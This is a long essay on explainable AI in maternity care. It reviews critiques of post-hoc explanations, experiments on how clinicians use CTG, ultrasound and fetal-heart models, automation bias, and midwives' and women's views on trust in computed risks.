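Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, argue that regulators should not require explanations for the predictions of opaque medical systems. They object only to post-hoc explanations, not to interpretable models. The reasons given in a post-hoc explanation may not be what produced the prediction, so the user gets "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the system works. The explanations for two nearly identical patients may be quite different. After a mistake, investigators may follow the stated reasons and miss the real fault.

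Part of this criticism does not apply to SHAP. Babic and colleagues mainly describe explanations that approximate the opaque model, whereas SHAP values, when the software computes them exactly, add up to the actual prediction. The false impression can still arise, as with the 33% and 30% in the invented induction model. Developers can measure instability by changing a woman's details slightly and checking whether the order of the bars changes.

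Babic and colleagues also warn that people turn explanations into stories. In the ambulance study, for example, blood glucose ranked surprisingly high among the inputs. Wach and colleagues suggest that this is because glucose rises with exertion and stress as labour advances. But crews had measured it in only about 20% of the women, and the program had filled in the rest. Wach and colleagues concede that the ranking may partly reflect whom the crews chose to test. A reader who saw only the ranking would have little reason to doubt the explanation about exertion, because it is plausible.

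Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion about decisions for individual patients. They think current explanation methods are unlikely to earn clinicians' trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias, as people hope they will. They prefer thorough validation in varied populations.

Eberhard, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an interpretable longitudinal preeclampsia risk prediction*, used SHAP to make the predictions of a New England pre-eclampsia model interpretable. Depending on the week of pregnancy, the AUC was between 0.71 and 0.80 at their own hospitals, and between 0.57 and 0.70 among first-time mothers at eight other American sites. SHAP values would have added up to the prediction equally well for the new women, so only the external test revealed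 how much less accurate the model was for them.

Defenders of explanation reply that validation can miss problems too. According to *The crucial role of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in improving health care*, performance figures alone cannot guarantee that a system is fair and reliable, and explanations let people question how it reaches its results. The two models with an AUC of 0.97 support this. Both were excellent by that figure alone, but a ranking of inputs would have put the stage of labour or the units of blood at the top and prompted anyone who knew the field to ask why. In Ohio, the ranking also revealed faulty labels that the AUC had not.

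These replies show that explanations are useful to developers and reviewers who examine a model over many cases and have time to follow up anything odd. That is compatible with what Ghassemi and colleagues say about individual patients. A midwife looking at one chart has no comparable way to tell a sensible pattern from a fault, unless the top bar shows something she can see is false, such as a mistyped BMI. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, observe that an explanation may persuade people without giving much evidence that the prediction is dependable.

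*The AI/ML Wars* (2022) frames the dispute as a choice between explaining opaque models and testing them. The choice is less stark for models built on ordinary maternity records, because developers can often avoid opacity altogether. Babic and colleagues accept that insisting on simpler models does little harm where the data are structured and complex models perform no better. They even prefer interpretable models for sharing out scarce treatment fairly, despite some loss of accuracy. Places at a high-risk antenatal clinic would be one example. Household income and ethnicity were among the most influential inputs in Li and colleagues' Swedish and Singaporean models, and a woman who missed out on a place could fairly ask how they had affected the decision.

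For systems that have to stay opaque, Babic and colleagues suggest letting people change the inputs and see how the output changes. A midwife and a woman could do this with the Australian calculator, and in the invented example they would find the 30% that the bars did not show. They would still be learning about the model, because entering a lower BMI shows what it predicts for a different woman, not what would happen to this woman if she lost weight.

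Babic and colleagues also expect explanations to make clinicians overconfident. Researchers can't test this with records of past births, because it is a claim about how people behave when they see a prediction.

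## Experiments with clinicians: do predictions and explanations improve judgement?

Researchers can test Babic and colleagues' prediction that explanations make clinicians overconfident by showing clinicians cases with known outcomes, with and without a model's output, and comparing their judgements. They can also test whether predictions improve judgement, and whether explanations improve it further. Most of these experiments in maternity care are small and use ultrasound images. The largest concerns CTG, and a quarter of its participants were midwives.

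### Predicting acidaemia with a model's help

For *Randomised study of human machine collaboration for cardiotocography interpretation during labour*, Ben M'Barek, Ben M'Barek and colleagues (2026) recruited 211 clinicians in 23 countries: 54 midwives, 74 obstetricians and 83 residents (doctors still training in the specialty). On a website, each clinician worked through up to 100 CTG traces from the public Czech database that O'Sullivan and colleagues also used. Each trace covered the last 45 minutes before a vaginal birth and appeared with the baby's sex and weight and the length of the pregnancy. The clinician predicted whether the baby's cord pH would be below 7.15, as it was for half the babies, and then learned whether the prediction was right. For each participant, the website randomly chose two-thirds of the traces to show with a computer analysis. Half the participants read 19 traces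 or fewer, but more than a quarter read all 100.

The analysis came from a logistic regression that Ben M'Barek, Jauvion and colleagues (2023) introduced in *DeepCTG® 1.0*. It has four inputs, all from the last 30 minutes of the trace: the lowest and highest baseline heart rate, and the total areas of the accelerations (temporary rises) and decelerations. Clinicians saw the trace with its baseline, accelerations and decelerations marked, along with a probability of acidaemia, a risk label (low, moderate or high) and a breakdown of the risk by input. Because the model was interpretable, the breakdown needed no post-hoc method such as SHAP.

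| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 2,663 | 5,556 |
| Correct predictions | 54.0% | 61.4% |
| Sensitivity | 49.3% | 61.7% |
| Specificity | 58.7% | 61.2% |

Clinicians reading alone did only slightly better than guessing, which would have been right half the time. With the model they recognised 12 more in every 100 babies with acidaemia, and the small difference in specificity could be due to chance. Midwives, obstetricians and residents all improved, as did both junior and senior staff. *Large-scale analysis of interobserver agreement and reliability in cardiotocography interpretation during labor* (Ben M'Barek, Ben M'Barek and colleagues, 2024), an earlier survey on the same website without computer help, found a success rate of 58% overall and 61% among midwives. Volunteers' success rates evidently differ by several points from one study to the next, but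 that can't explain the gain in the 2026 experiment, because each participant read traces both with and without the model.

The clinicians would have done better still by copying the model, which was right in 67.5% of the cases where they disagreed with it. The authors seem to have swapped two disagreement rates, which the published text gives as 31.6% without the model's help and 41.0% with it. Their overall rate of 34.6% follows only if 31.6% is the assisted rate, since the figures as printed would average 38.0%. It would also be odd for clinicians to disagree with the model more often when they could see its answer.

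On a yes-or-no question, one side must be right whenever the two disagree, so these figures also give the model's accuracy on its own. With the rates swapped back, the model was right on about 71% of traces, ten percentage points more than the clinicians who used it. Ben M'Barek and colleagues report that assisted clinicians matched the model only for the sickest babies, those with a pH below 7.05. In every milder range the model did better, even though the clinicians could see its prediction. When clinicians overruled the model, they were right about a third of the time.

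This casts doubt on the hope, discussed by Hatherley and colleagues, that clinicians will make good use of a model they can understand. The breakdown may even have discouraged some of them from relying on the model. When Ben M'Barek and colleagues examined the inputs one at a time in 2023, a larger area of accelerations was associated with a *higher* risk of a low pH, whereas midwives learn to see accelerations as a sign of a healthy baby. A midwife who sees them listed as a reason for alarm could reasonably suspect a fault. The experiment did not examine why people overruled the model, and assisted clinicians always saw the breakdown together with the probability, so we cannot tell whether the breakdown helped or hindered them.

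Ben M'Barek and colleagues also found that the model made clinicians' judgements more alike. Agreement rose between professions, between countries and between levels of experience, as expected when everyone sees the same percentage. The standard deviation of individual success rates fell from 12.0 to 8.2 points, but much of that may be an artefact. Each participant read about twice as many traces with the model as without it. Doubling the number of readings reduces the chance variation in a success rate by a factor of about 1.4, and the reported standard deviation fell by a factor of 1.5.

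### From the test set to a labour ward

Clinicians who predicted acidaemia with the model's help were right 61% of the time, but half of the babies in the experiment had it. Suppose instead that 300 of 10,000 babies (3%) had it, and that the clinicians' sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

| Per 10,000 births | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Babies with acidaemia recognised | 148 | 185 |
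| Babies with acidaemia missed | 152 | 115 |
| False alarms | 4,006 | 3,764 |
| Positive predictive value | 3.6% | 4.7% |

Only about 5% of the alarms clinicians raised with the model's help would now be correct, compared with 15% at 10% prevalence. The model would still be useful, since clinicians would recognise 37 more babies with acidaemia without raising more false alarms. But they would raise an alarm in nearly four out of ten labours, which is more than any ward could act on. In practice, they would notice that acidaemia was rare and become less willing to predict it, so they would raise fewer false alarms but miss more cases. The experiment can't show how large either change would be.

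The percentages on the screen may need the same correction. When Ben M'Barek and colleagues fitted the model in 2023, they gave babies with and without a low pH equal total weight, as if half of all babies had one. If they fitted the version in the experiment in the same way, a reading of 80% means four babies with a low pH (cases) to every one without, in a population where the two are equally common. Where there are 3 cases to every 97 non-cases, the same reading means 12 cases to 97 non-cases, a risk of 11%. On the illustrative thresholds used earlier, that is well above the threshold for calling an obstetrician (2%) and well below the one for an emergency caesarean (50%). The breakdown wouldn't alert a midwife to the problem, because it shows only each input's contribution relative to the others, and those proportions would be the same if the screen showed 11%.

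Leaving out caesareans also makes the test less like a labour ward. Ben M'Barek and colleagues excluded them because the recording may stop some time before the birth, so the final trace may not match the cord pH. The reason is sound, but staff were often most worried during these labours. In the two hospital datasets used in the 2023 paper, 16% of babies born by caesarean had a pH below 7.05, compared with 6% of the others. Ben M'Barek and colleagues warned in that paper that removing caesareans from such data could create a strong selection bias.

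The comparison between the model and the clinicians probably flatters the model too. Its developers had already validated it on this Czech database, where it reached an AUC of 0.74 after training on other collections. One of those collections included 100 births from Brno, the city whose university hospital supplied the Czech database, and the developers had chosen the four inputs using all the collections together. The model may do less well on traces from a hospital that played no part in its development. (Two authors of the 2026 paper hold shares in Genos Care, a company whose research department took part in building the model.)

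Participants predicted a pH but did not have to decide how to act on it. Ben M'Barek and colleagues conclude from the unchanged specificity that the model need not lead to more unnecessary interventions, but a clinician may operate on a suspicion that she would not enter as a prediction on a website. Finding out whether the model changes how often clinicians intervene requires trials with women in labour, such as the one that Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues (2017) report in *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*.

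Midwives using the website also had none of the bedside evidence that can justify overruling a program. Bjerring and Busch's advice to defer to the more accurate source looks right under these conditions, but the experiment doesn't test whether it holds for a midwife on a labour ward.

### Adding the explanation separately

To find out what an explanation adds, researchers must also show clinicians the prediction without it. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) did this in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, with nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar in Britain. The participants estimated the length of a pregnancy from a single ultrasound image of the baby's head. Sonographers normally measure the head and look the result up on a growth chart, but here they had to judge by eye, which they are not trained to do.

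All ten participants assessed 65 images three times, with at least a day between rounds. In the first round they worked without the model. In the second they saw its estimate, a range of about two weeks, and in the third they also saw its explanation. The model was a deep network designed to compare parts of an image with parts of its training images. Its "this looks like that" explanations highlighted up to four matching regions in the new scan and in older scans of known age.

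| | Average error | Estimates within the model's range | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 23.5 days | 35% | 3.18 |
| With the prediction | 15.7 days | 70% | 3.33 |
| With the prediction and explanation | 14.3 days | 73% | 3.39 |

The prediction clearly helped, cutting the average error by a third. Adding the explanation reduced the error further, but not by a statistically significant amount. Nicolson and colleagues compared the rounds as if different people had taken part in each, which wastes information, but they also published each participant's change. Across the ten participants, the error fell by an average of 1.4 days with the explanation, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 4.5 days to a rise of 1.7 days. The results are therefore compatible with either a useful benefit or a small harm. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so here too people would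 have done better by adopting its answer.

The effect of the explanation varied widely between participants. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, two participants cut their average error by a further 7.1 days each, while the average error of two others rose by more than 4 days. One of those two wrote that the explanations had made them lose interest in the algorithm's predictions. The other had found it interesting to see how the algorithm reached its estimates. A third participant, whose error hardly changed, wrote that proof of the algorithm's accuracy was all the explanation they needed, which is close to what Durán and Jongsma argue.

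Participants who said that the explanations had helped them tended to be the ones who improved. It would be more useful to know in advance who will benefit, but nothing the researchers asked beforehand predicted this, including age, years of experience and familiarity with machine learning. Even the link with perceived helpfulness could be due to chance. Nicolson and colleagues tested nearly 50 factors on ten people and found three statistically significant associations, when chance alone would produce about two.

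The explanations didn't increase trust, as they are supposed to. Agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though neither change was statistically significant. The questionnaire measured whether participants expected the algorithm to be useful and correct, not the goodwill or commitment that philosophers associate with trust. Reliance didn't clearly change either. Participants were less comfortable with the idea of using machine learning to date pregnancies in their own practice after the experiment (3.5) than before it (4.3), although the model had considerably improved their accuracy.

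Confidence rose without a clear improvement in accuracy, the pattern Babic and colleagues predicted. The evidence is weak, because the rise was only 0.06 points and everyone saw the explanations last, on their third time doing the task. More encouragingly, Nicolson and colleagues noticed that participants who found the explanations helpful gave fewer middling confidence ratings and more high and more low ones, as they might if the explanations helped them see which estimates to doubt.

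### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, and this matters more than how much someone relies on the model overall. It is easy to score for a yes-or-no answer, but an estimated age is nearly always wrong by a few days. Nicolson and colleagues therefore compare the model's estimate with the one the person made alone. They define under-reliance as failing to move towards the model's estimate when it is closer to the truth, and over-reliance as moving towards it when it is further away.

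The following figures are invented, for a pregnancy whose true length is 200 days.

| Sonographer alone | Model | Sonographer after seeing the model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 205 | 210 | Appropriate |
| 220 | 205 | 220 | Under-reliance |
| 203 | 190 | 196 | Over-reliance |
| 203 | 190 | 203 | Appropriate |

By this measure, 65.8% of judgements were appropriate in the second round and 69.2% in the third, when participants also had the explanations, but the difference was not significant. In the third round, under-reliance, where sonographers gave too little weight to the model when its estimate was better than their own, was about twice as common as over-reliance.

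The measure ignores how far a person moves, so going from 220 to 219 in the first example would count as much as going to 205. It can also penalise a correct answer. If the true value is 200, a sonographer who first estimates 195 and moves to 200 after seeing the model's estimate of 206 is scored as over-reliant, because the model's estimate was slightly further from the truth than their own.

The measure also depends on hindsight. A sonographer can't know which estimate is closer for a given image, only which source is usually closer. If she adopted the model's estimate every time, she would cut her average error to about 9.4 days but still count as over-reliant on every image where her own estimate was closer. The measure is useful for showing the direction in which people err, but a ward that used it to rank staff might penalise them for following a sensible policy.

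### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's wrong output even though one's own judgement or other available evidence would have led to a better answer. It includes acting on a false alarm and overlooking a problem because no alarm has sounded. To detect it, researchers need to compare how the same clinicians judge cases the model gets wrong, with and without its output. An overall success rate can hide the bias, because a model that is usually right can raise clinicians' average accuracy while misleading them in the cases it gets wrong.

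*Interaction between clinicians and artificial intelligence to detect fetal atrioventricular septal defects* (Day, Mathew and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with ten specialists at a London hospital (two consultants, three trainee doctors and five sonographers). They looked at 500 still images of fetal hearts, half of which showed an atrioventricular septal defect, a hole in the centre of the heart between the chambers. Each image came up four times in random order: on its own, with the model's answer, with the answer and a percentage for its confidence, and with all of these plus a heat map of the areas that had influenced the model most. The participants knew how accurate the model was and that half of the images showed the defect.

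| What the clinicians saw | Correct, all images | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 84.4% | 86.5% | 76.1% |
| Image and answer | 86.5% | 90.8% | 69.3% |
| Image, answer and confidence | 85.0% | 90.1% | 64.9% |
| Image, answer, confidence and heat map | 85.8% | 90.7% | 64.4% (probably 66.4%) |

(The last figure looks like a misprint. Its confidence interval is centred on 66.4%, which is also the value that fits the overall accuracy of 85.8%.)

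The last column shows automation bias. On the images that the model got wrong, clinicians were right 76% of the time by themselves, but only 69% of the time when they saw the model's answer. The extra information made them follow the model's mistakes more often, although it was meant to help them recognise those mistakes. Day and colleagues suggest that the heat map was reassuring because it highlighted the correct part of the heart on many of the images that the model misjudged. Clinicians could easily take this as a sign that the model had also interpreted that part correctly.

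The model's answer nevertheless improved the clinicians' accuracy overall, although the model alone was right on only 79.8% of the images, less often than they were. Some philosophers look for this complementarity, in which clinician and model together do better than either alone, as a sign of a reliable system. Neither the CTG experiment nor the one on dating pregnancies found it. One likely reason it appeared here is that these clinicians were working in their own specialty and knew enough to reject many of the model's errors.

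Whether advice helps on balance depends on how often it is right. When clinicians saw the model's answer alone, they gained 4.3 points if it was right and lost 6.8 if it was wrong. If they reacted the same way to a worse model, the losses would outweigh the gains once its accuracy fell below about 61%. When they also saw the confidence percentage, they gained 3.6 points and lost 11.2, which raises the break-even accuracy to about 76%, only just below what this model achieved. Models usually perform worse at a new hospital, and with the percentage shown, a much smaller drop would be enough to make the advice harmful on balance.

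Ben M'Barek and colleagues did not split their CTG results in this way, but the split can be estimated from their figures if the two disagreement rates are swapped back. On traces that the model judged correctly, its help raised the clinicians' success from about 59% to 71%. On traces it got wrong, their success fell from about 42% to 38%. That drop is small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment provides only weak evidence of automation bias and much stronger evidence that clinicians ignored good advice.

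All of these experiments probably miss the kind of automation bias that develops with habit. Participants looked at one image at a time, knew they were taking part in a test, and saw a wrong output in roughly every fourth or fifth case. In the CTG experiment, they also found out after each trace whether they had been right. A midwife who has seen hundreds of reassuring outputs, nearly all of them correct, and is also looking after another woman has far more reason to stop checking. But she also has other evidence that could expose an error, as does a sonographer who can move the probe and look at the heart from another angle. The experiments could therefore underestimate or overestimate automation bias in routine care.

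### What clinicians prefer

Some experiments mainly record clinicians' opinions of a system. In Zhu, Sui and colleagues' *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians each assessed five patients with a system called AICare and five without it. AICare plots a patient's predicted risk over successive visits, lists the measurements that contributed most to the prediction, and adds a short assessment written by a language model. Thirteen of the clinicians worked in kidney medicine. The other three were obstetricians in Beijing, who estimated the risk that women expecting twins or more would give birth before 37 weeks.

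The obstetricians' average confidence in their assessments rose from 2.87 to 3.20 out of 5 and their reported workload fell slightly, but with only three people, neither change means much. They rated their trust in the system at 4.4 out of 7, the lowest of the three departments. One said the explanations helped her understand why she and the system disagreed, but she found the written advice too general and wanted the risks stated explicitly at fixed points such as 28 and 34 weeks. Another distrusted the way the system filled in missing values. The researchers deliberately included some patients for whom the model was wrong, which could have revealed automation bias. However, they report accuracy only for kidney specialists at one hospital, so we can't tell whether the obstetricians were right to feel more confident.

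Zhu and colleagues also warn that junior clinicians may accept the system's output too passively. They base this on juniors clicking and hovering over the charts less than seniors did, which doesn't show that they accepted wrong answers. The junior kidney specialists' accuracy did fall, from 73% without the system to 60% with it, but there were only three of them, with five patients each in each condition, so the difference is two answers.

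In *Bridging the Trust Gap* by Yesmin, Shirmin and Bristy (2026), 14 doctors in Bangladesh, three of them in obstetrics, compared three ways of presenting a predicted risk for a pregnant woman. One gave little more than the risk score, and another added SHAP values. The third, a hybrid, combined SHAP values with the woman's measurements and readable rules about age, blood pressure and blood sugar. The doctors each judged three cases and preferred the hybrid in 30 of 42 responses (71%). In 55% of responses they said they would trust the explanation in clinical practice, and in another 31% they said "maybe". They rated its clarity at about 3 out of 5.

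The study did not test whether the hybrid made the doctors' own judgements more accurate, so the 71% measures only preference. It is also unclear which feature they preferred, since the hybrid was also the version that showed the woman's measurements alongside the prediction. They may have valued seeing her blood pressure more than the rules or the bars. The doctors pointed out that the model left out earlier births and how far along the pregnancy was, both of which they would want to know before judging any woman's risk.

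Bashir, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans*, likewise report that a panel of clinicians found a system's explanations useful in 75% of cases. This matters for a tool that tells sonographers how to improve an image, since they will ignore feedback that makes no sense to them, but it does not measure whether their scans got better.

Preference can be a poor guide to whether an explanation is true. In the Bangladeshi model, the most influential input was access to healthcare in the woman's region. The dataset lacked this information, so Yesmin and colleagues added synthetic scores based on public statistics for the country's eight divisions. The SHAP ranking correctly reflected how heavily the model used these scores, and a doctor could find it plausible because women who live far from a hospital often fare worse. But the explanation would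 not have shown the doctor that the scores were not observations of the women in the data.

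## Interviews and surveys: what midwives and obstetricians say they need

In the CTG experiment, clinicians often overruled a model that was right more often than they were, and nobody asked them why. In interviews and surveys, midwives and doctors have said what would make them willing to act on a computed risk. Their answers are weaker evidence than their behaviour, particularly because most of the clinicians in these studies had never used such a tool.

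### Thirteen interviews about the Oxford system

In *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance*, Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou (2024) report interviews with eight obstetricians and five midwives in England about OxSys. This Oxford program combines a computer analysis of the CTG with the woman's clinical risk factors to estimate the risk to her baby. The prototype was based on the records of 59,279 births at term, according to the University of Oxford's page *Antoniya Georgieva*. Georgieva leads the team developing OxSys, so the interviews were partly a way to find out what its future users would accept.

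OxSys was unfinished, and none of the thirteen interviewees had used it. The interviewer asked how they decided when to intervene in labour, briefly described the program, and then asked what they would need to know to consider it trustworthy. The interviews lasted 52 minutes on average. Dlugatch and colleagues sorted the answers into four themes.

Participants cared most about accuracy and speed. One midwife wanted a system that would "accurately predict a baby that's going to need support", ideally before the mother had gone through a day of labour. Another hoped for "something that wasn't previously picked up on, being picked up on". The published quotations are about identifying babies in trouble, and none mentions false alarms. One obstetrician said of her practice, "I don't want low risk, I want none." Taken literally, that implies a treatment threshold near zero, at which a clinician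 would operate on almost any alarm. Participants said fear of litigation contributed to this attitude.

They also wanted the program to take account of the individual woman. An obstetrician said that staff now read the trace first and then consider the woman's temperature, her progress and any meconium, and that a single combined risk would make more sense. A midwife writing a doctorate on continuity of care doubted that technology could do all of this. "They can't improve you feeling connected to someone," she said, and described noticing that something about a woman was slightly different.

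The clinicians cared little whether a company or a university had built the tool, "as long as it works and it's reliable", as one midwife said. An obstetrician set a higher standard and wanted proof that the tool improved outcomes in a real clinical setting.

The midwives and obstetricians wanted the developers to be open about how they had made and tested the tool. One midwife's concern was "not who, it's the what process, what ethics, what cohort, what population size". She also wanted to know in which circumstances the tool failed. An obstetrician asked for its sensitivity and specificity, its margins of error and the number of traces it was based on.

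A manufacturer could answer all of these questions about a network even if nobody could follow how it works. In the published quotations, no interviewee asks how the program would reach its result for a particular woman. The interviewees' requests resemble the indicators of reliability that Durán and Jongsma recommend, and the obstetrician who wanted better outcomes was in effect asking for the kind of evidence doctors expect of a drug.

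### Trust and reliance

Dlugatch and colleagues conclude that these clinicians wanted reliability, not a partner they could trust. Using a distinction from the philosopher Benjamin McCraw, they argue that the interviewees wanted to trust *that* an output was correct but were not prepared to trust *in* the system, as one might trust in a colleague.

People can rely on someone without trusting her. In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, Hatherley imagines a burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday and plans his break-in accordingly. He relies on her to leave again, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her to. A patient in pain who goes to his family doctor of fifteen years both relies on her and trusts her.

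Philosophers mainly explain the difference between trust and reliance by appealing to either motives or obligations. Russell Hardin, who appeals to motives, says that I trust you only if I believe you take my interests into account because they are mine, and Annette Baier and Karen Jones say something similar about goodwill. Those who appeal to obligations say that if I merely rely on you to do something, I predict that you will do it, whereas if I trust you, I also think you ought to do it, and I can blame you if you don't.

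Hatherley argues that an AI system cannot be trusted on either account. It has no motives, and if it misses a diagnosis and the patient dies, people will blame the designers, the clinician or the hospital. It can therefore be reliable but not trustworthy. If doctors have the duty Bjerring and Busch describe, to defer to more accurate systems, he thinks patients will come to depend on something they cannot trust, and medicine will lose part of what makes it valuable. But he allows that little would change if the system remained a tool like a stethoscope, since patients would still trust the person who interprets it.

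The English interviewees were thinking of a tool of this kind. "It's our brain that thinks what is right for the patient," one obstetrician said, and another pointed out that nobody could tell a court, "Oh the computer told me it's okay." If clinicians kept relying on their own judgment, a woman could go on trusting her midwife or doctor much as before. But decisions about her care might be less accurate if they overruled good advice as often as clinicians did in the CTG experiment.

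Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, makes three objections to Hatherley. First, on at least one theory, Mark Coeckelbergh's, an artificial agent counts as trustworthy if people believe it will do what it is supposed to do. Second, even if that theory is wrong, Mainz says, patients mostly care whether the system is accurate and consistent. He compares complaining that it cannot be trusted to complaining that a vintage sports car doesn't love its owner. Third, he denies that trust creates obligations by itself. In his example, a patient trusts his doctor not to tell his wife that a blood transfusion from their daughter could save him, and Mainz finds it implausible that the doctor is morally obliged to stay silent.

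The point about what patients care about is persuasive as far as the software goes. A midwife loses nothing if OxSys has no goodwill towards her. But she can't observe its reliability, and has to take it from people who could have left out the hospitals where the program did badly. Dlugatch and colleagues go too far when they say that participants had no moral expectations of the institutions behind the tool. Several wanted assurance that the research had been done "in a very ethical way", and some trusted universities such as Oxford because of their reputation. They seem to have wanted to rely on the program and to trust the people who had tested it. *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning* (De Proost and Pozzi, 2024) also focuses on the institutions.

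### How far the interviews can be generalised

Dlugatch and colleagues stopped after thirteen interviews because further ones were no longer producing new ideas. They cite guidance that nine to seventeen interviews can be enough for a narrowly defined group, but theirs contained two professions and only five midwives. A random sample of five midwives would miss a view held by one midwife in five about a third of the time. This sample was not random, since the researchers found participants through social media, personal contacts and recommendations. No participant is quoted as wanting to see inside the model, but given these limits, that is weak evidence that midwives don't want to.

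The scenario respondents are asked to imagine matters even more. A general description of a program gives them no surprising result to explain, so they can easily be satisfied with its sensitivity and specificity. They may want more if they imagine the program showing a high risk for a woman who seems perfectly well and wants to know why.

Participants also wanted to assess the evidence themselves, but Dlugatch and colleagues admit it is unclear how well people without expertise in AI can do this. The sensitivity and specificity the obstetrician asked for would not be enough, because both can look excellent even when most alarms are false or earlier treatment has distorted the records. The midwife's questions about the cohort and where the tool fails are better, but she would still need to be able to recognise a bad answer.

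Many future midwives may struggle to check the evidence for machine-learning tools themselves. Kotzki, Knepfler and colleagues (2026), in *AI Literacy and Training Needs Among French Midwifery Students*, surveyed 190 students in the first half of 2025. Of these, 57% said they were familiar with basic statistics, 11% with machine learning and 7% with deep learning. The students rated their own knowledge, and the survey did not cover experienced midwives in England. Still, the results suggest that most midwives will need a specialist body to check the evidence for them, as Schmidt and Blatt recommend. Dlugatch and colleagues note that there is not yet a reliable and widely accepted system for validating medical AI, which gives clinicians good reason to stay critical.

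### What clinicians asked after trying a tool

Clinicians ask different questions once they have tried a tool. In *Multicenter Usability Evaluation and Co-Development of a Digital Decision-Support Tool*, Tome, Laurent and colleagues (2026) had 15 midwives and 11 doctors at three English hospitals try Fit4Labour, a later program from the same Oxford group. It analyses the CTG at the start of labour together with the woman's risk factors, then gives a colour and a number for the risk of severe harm to the baby, such as stillbirth, seizures or a brain injury. Participants entered four invented cases and then discussed the tool in groups or interviews.

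They found the tool easy to use, and at the two hospitals that tested the final version it scored 85.8 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. They also wanted to see how much each factor contributed to the risk score, a request nobody is quoted as making in the earlier interviews. They noticed that the tool left out reduced fetal movements, babies small for their gestational age, earlier stillbirths and bleeding in pregnancy. One Oxford doctor worried that it would look very accurate without being so.

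A midwife would probably find the list of the tool's inputs more useful than their weights. If she knows that the tool ignores earlier stillbirths, she can allow for that when caring for a woman who has had one. The weights would not tell her what was causing the baby's trouble.

Neither would show a midwife how often the tool misses a baby. In an analysis of records from more than 147,000 births, the tool used the first 20 minutes of the trace and missed about two in three of the babies who later showed signs of severe harm. A green result should therefore give her little reassurance.

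The tool's developers helped run the evaluation, and hospital managers recruited the participants, which may have favoured staff who like technology. The study shows that some participants wanted to see the weights, but Tome and colleagues don't say how many.

Tommy's Clinical Decision Support Tool estimates the risks of preterm birth and of a poorly working placenta. Carter, Anumba and colleagues (2026), in *Tommy's Clinical Decision Support Tool*, surveyed 91 staff, 70 of them midwives, at three English maternity services when the tool was already in use. Of the 73 who answered about risk results, 26 had been concerned about one at least once, and 18 of 72 had been concerned about the care the tool recommended. Some thought the tool was too simple for complicated pregnancies. Others worried that they could not explain a result when the reason for it wasn't obvious.

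The rules for using this tool also limit clinicians' judgement in a way that the OxSys interviewees did not have to consider. Staff may add to the care it recommends but must never reduce it, even if a midwife thinks a woman's result is too high.

### Midwives' worries about skills and time

Surveys reach more midwives than interviews do, but their questions are usually about AI in general. In a survey by Kotzki and colleagues, French students expected AI to change their profession more than they expected it to harm anyone.

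| Statement | Students who agreed (of 190) |
|---|---|
| Health students need education in AI | 88.9% |
| AI will dehumanise care | 81.1% |
| AI will erode clinicians' skills | 75.8% |
| AI will harm patients | 27.9% |

Only 26 of the students surveyed had taken any course or training in AI. Two-thirds said they would not be able to explain AI tools to patients, a serious gap if midwives are to discuss computed risks with women. The survey had 112 questions, and 224 of the 414 people who opened it did not finish, so the results may overrepresent students interested in the subject. It is also unclear what the students understood by "AI". Eight students also gave interviews and mostly talked about everyday chatbots, which have little in common with a model that estimates the risk of acidaemia.

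The worry about skills also came up among clinicians who tried Fit4Labour, one of whom said that "you will take shortcuts after a while". To find out whether this would happen, researchers would need to test repeatedly how well midwives read traces without help, before and after they had got used to a tool, rather than rely on an opinion survey.

For midwives already in practice, time may be the more pressing concern. Griewing, Teske and colleagues (2026), in *Digital maternity care in Germany*, surveyed 67 midwives and 62 midwifery students. Only 24% felt that they had enough time for the women in their care. Some 39% could imagine using AI in midwifery, compared with 72% for an electronic patient record. This looks more like unfamiliarity than opposition, because the average answer on AI was just above neutral and only half of the respondents had heard of its use elsewhere in healthcare.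 (The researchers recruited at a midwifery congress and through professional networks, so midwives in general may be less enthusiastic.)

A prediction tool might save midwives time by sparing low-risk women unnecessary appointments, but entering the data also takes time. When Carter and colleagues asked staff about Tommy's tool, one said that even five minutes "is too much to add on". Women often arrived for their first appointment without having registered, and clinics overran. Thirteen of the 91 staff surveyed said they had received no training.

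The review *Artificial Intelligence in Midwifery* (2025) found that midwives generally view AI positively but worry about empathy, privacy and impersonal care. It also links anxiety about AI to low trust and to feeling that one's job is under threat. None of the thirteen English interviewees mentioned a fear of being replaced. They may have been less anxious, or a tool described as support for their own decisions may not have seemed threatening.

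Few midwives can yet answer such questions from experience. In *Artificial intelligence technologies in pregnancy and childbirth care*, Cho and Ahn (2026) reviewed 20 studies of AI relevant to nursing or midwifery. Fourteen were about risk prediction models, and only one was about clinical decision support.

### What women want to know about their risk

Researchers have asked pregnant women about computed risks less often than they have asked clinicians. Lang, McIntosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring the acceptability of a risk prediction tool for cardiometabolic risk* that little is known about how women feel about being told, early in pregnancy, their personal risk of diabetes or high blood pressure. According to the review *Artificial intelligence for predicting and preventing adverse pregnancy outcomes* (2026), many women prefer a clinician to lead the conversation about risk,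 partly because they fear that AI would make care less personal.

Still, in the survey *Associations between pregnant women's attitudes toward, and literacy in, artificial intelligence* (2026), 54% of the women had used AI during pregnancy, most often ChatGPT, and 66% had a positive attitude towards it. But a woman chooses what to ask a chatbot and when, whereas at an antenatal appointment she may be given a risk estimate she didn't ask for.

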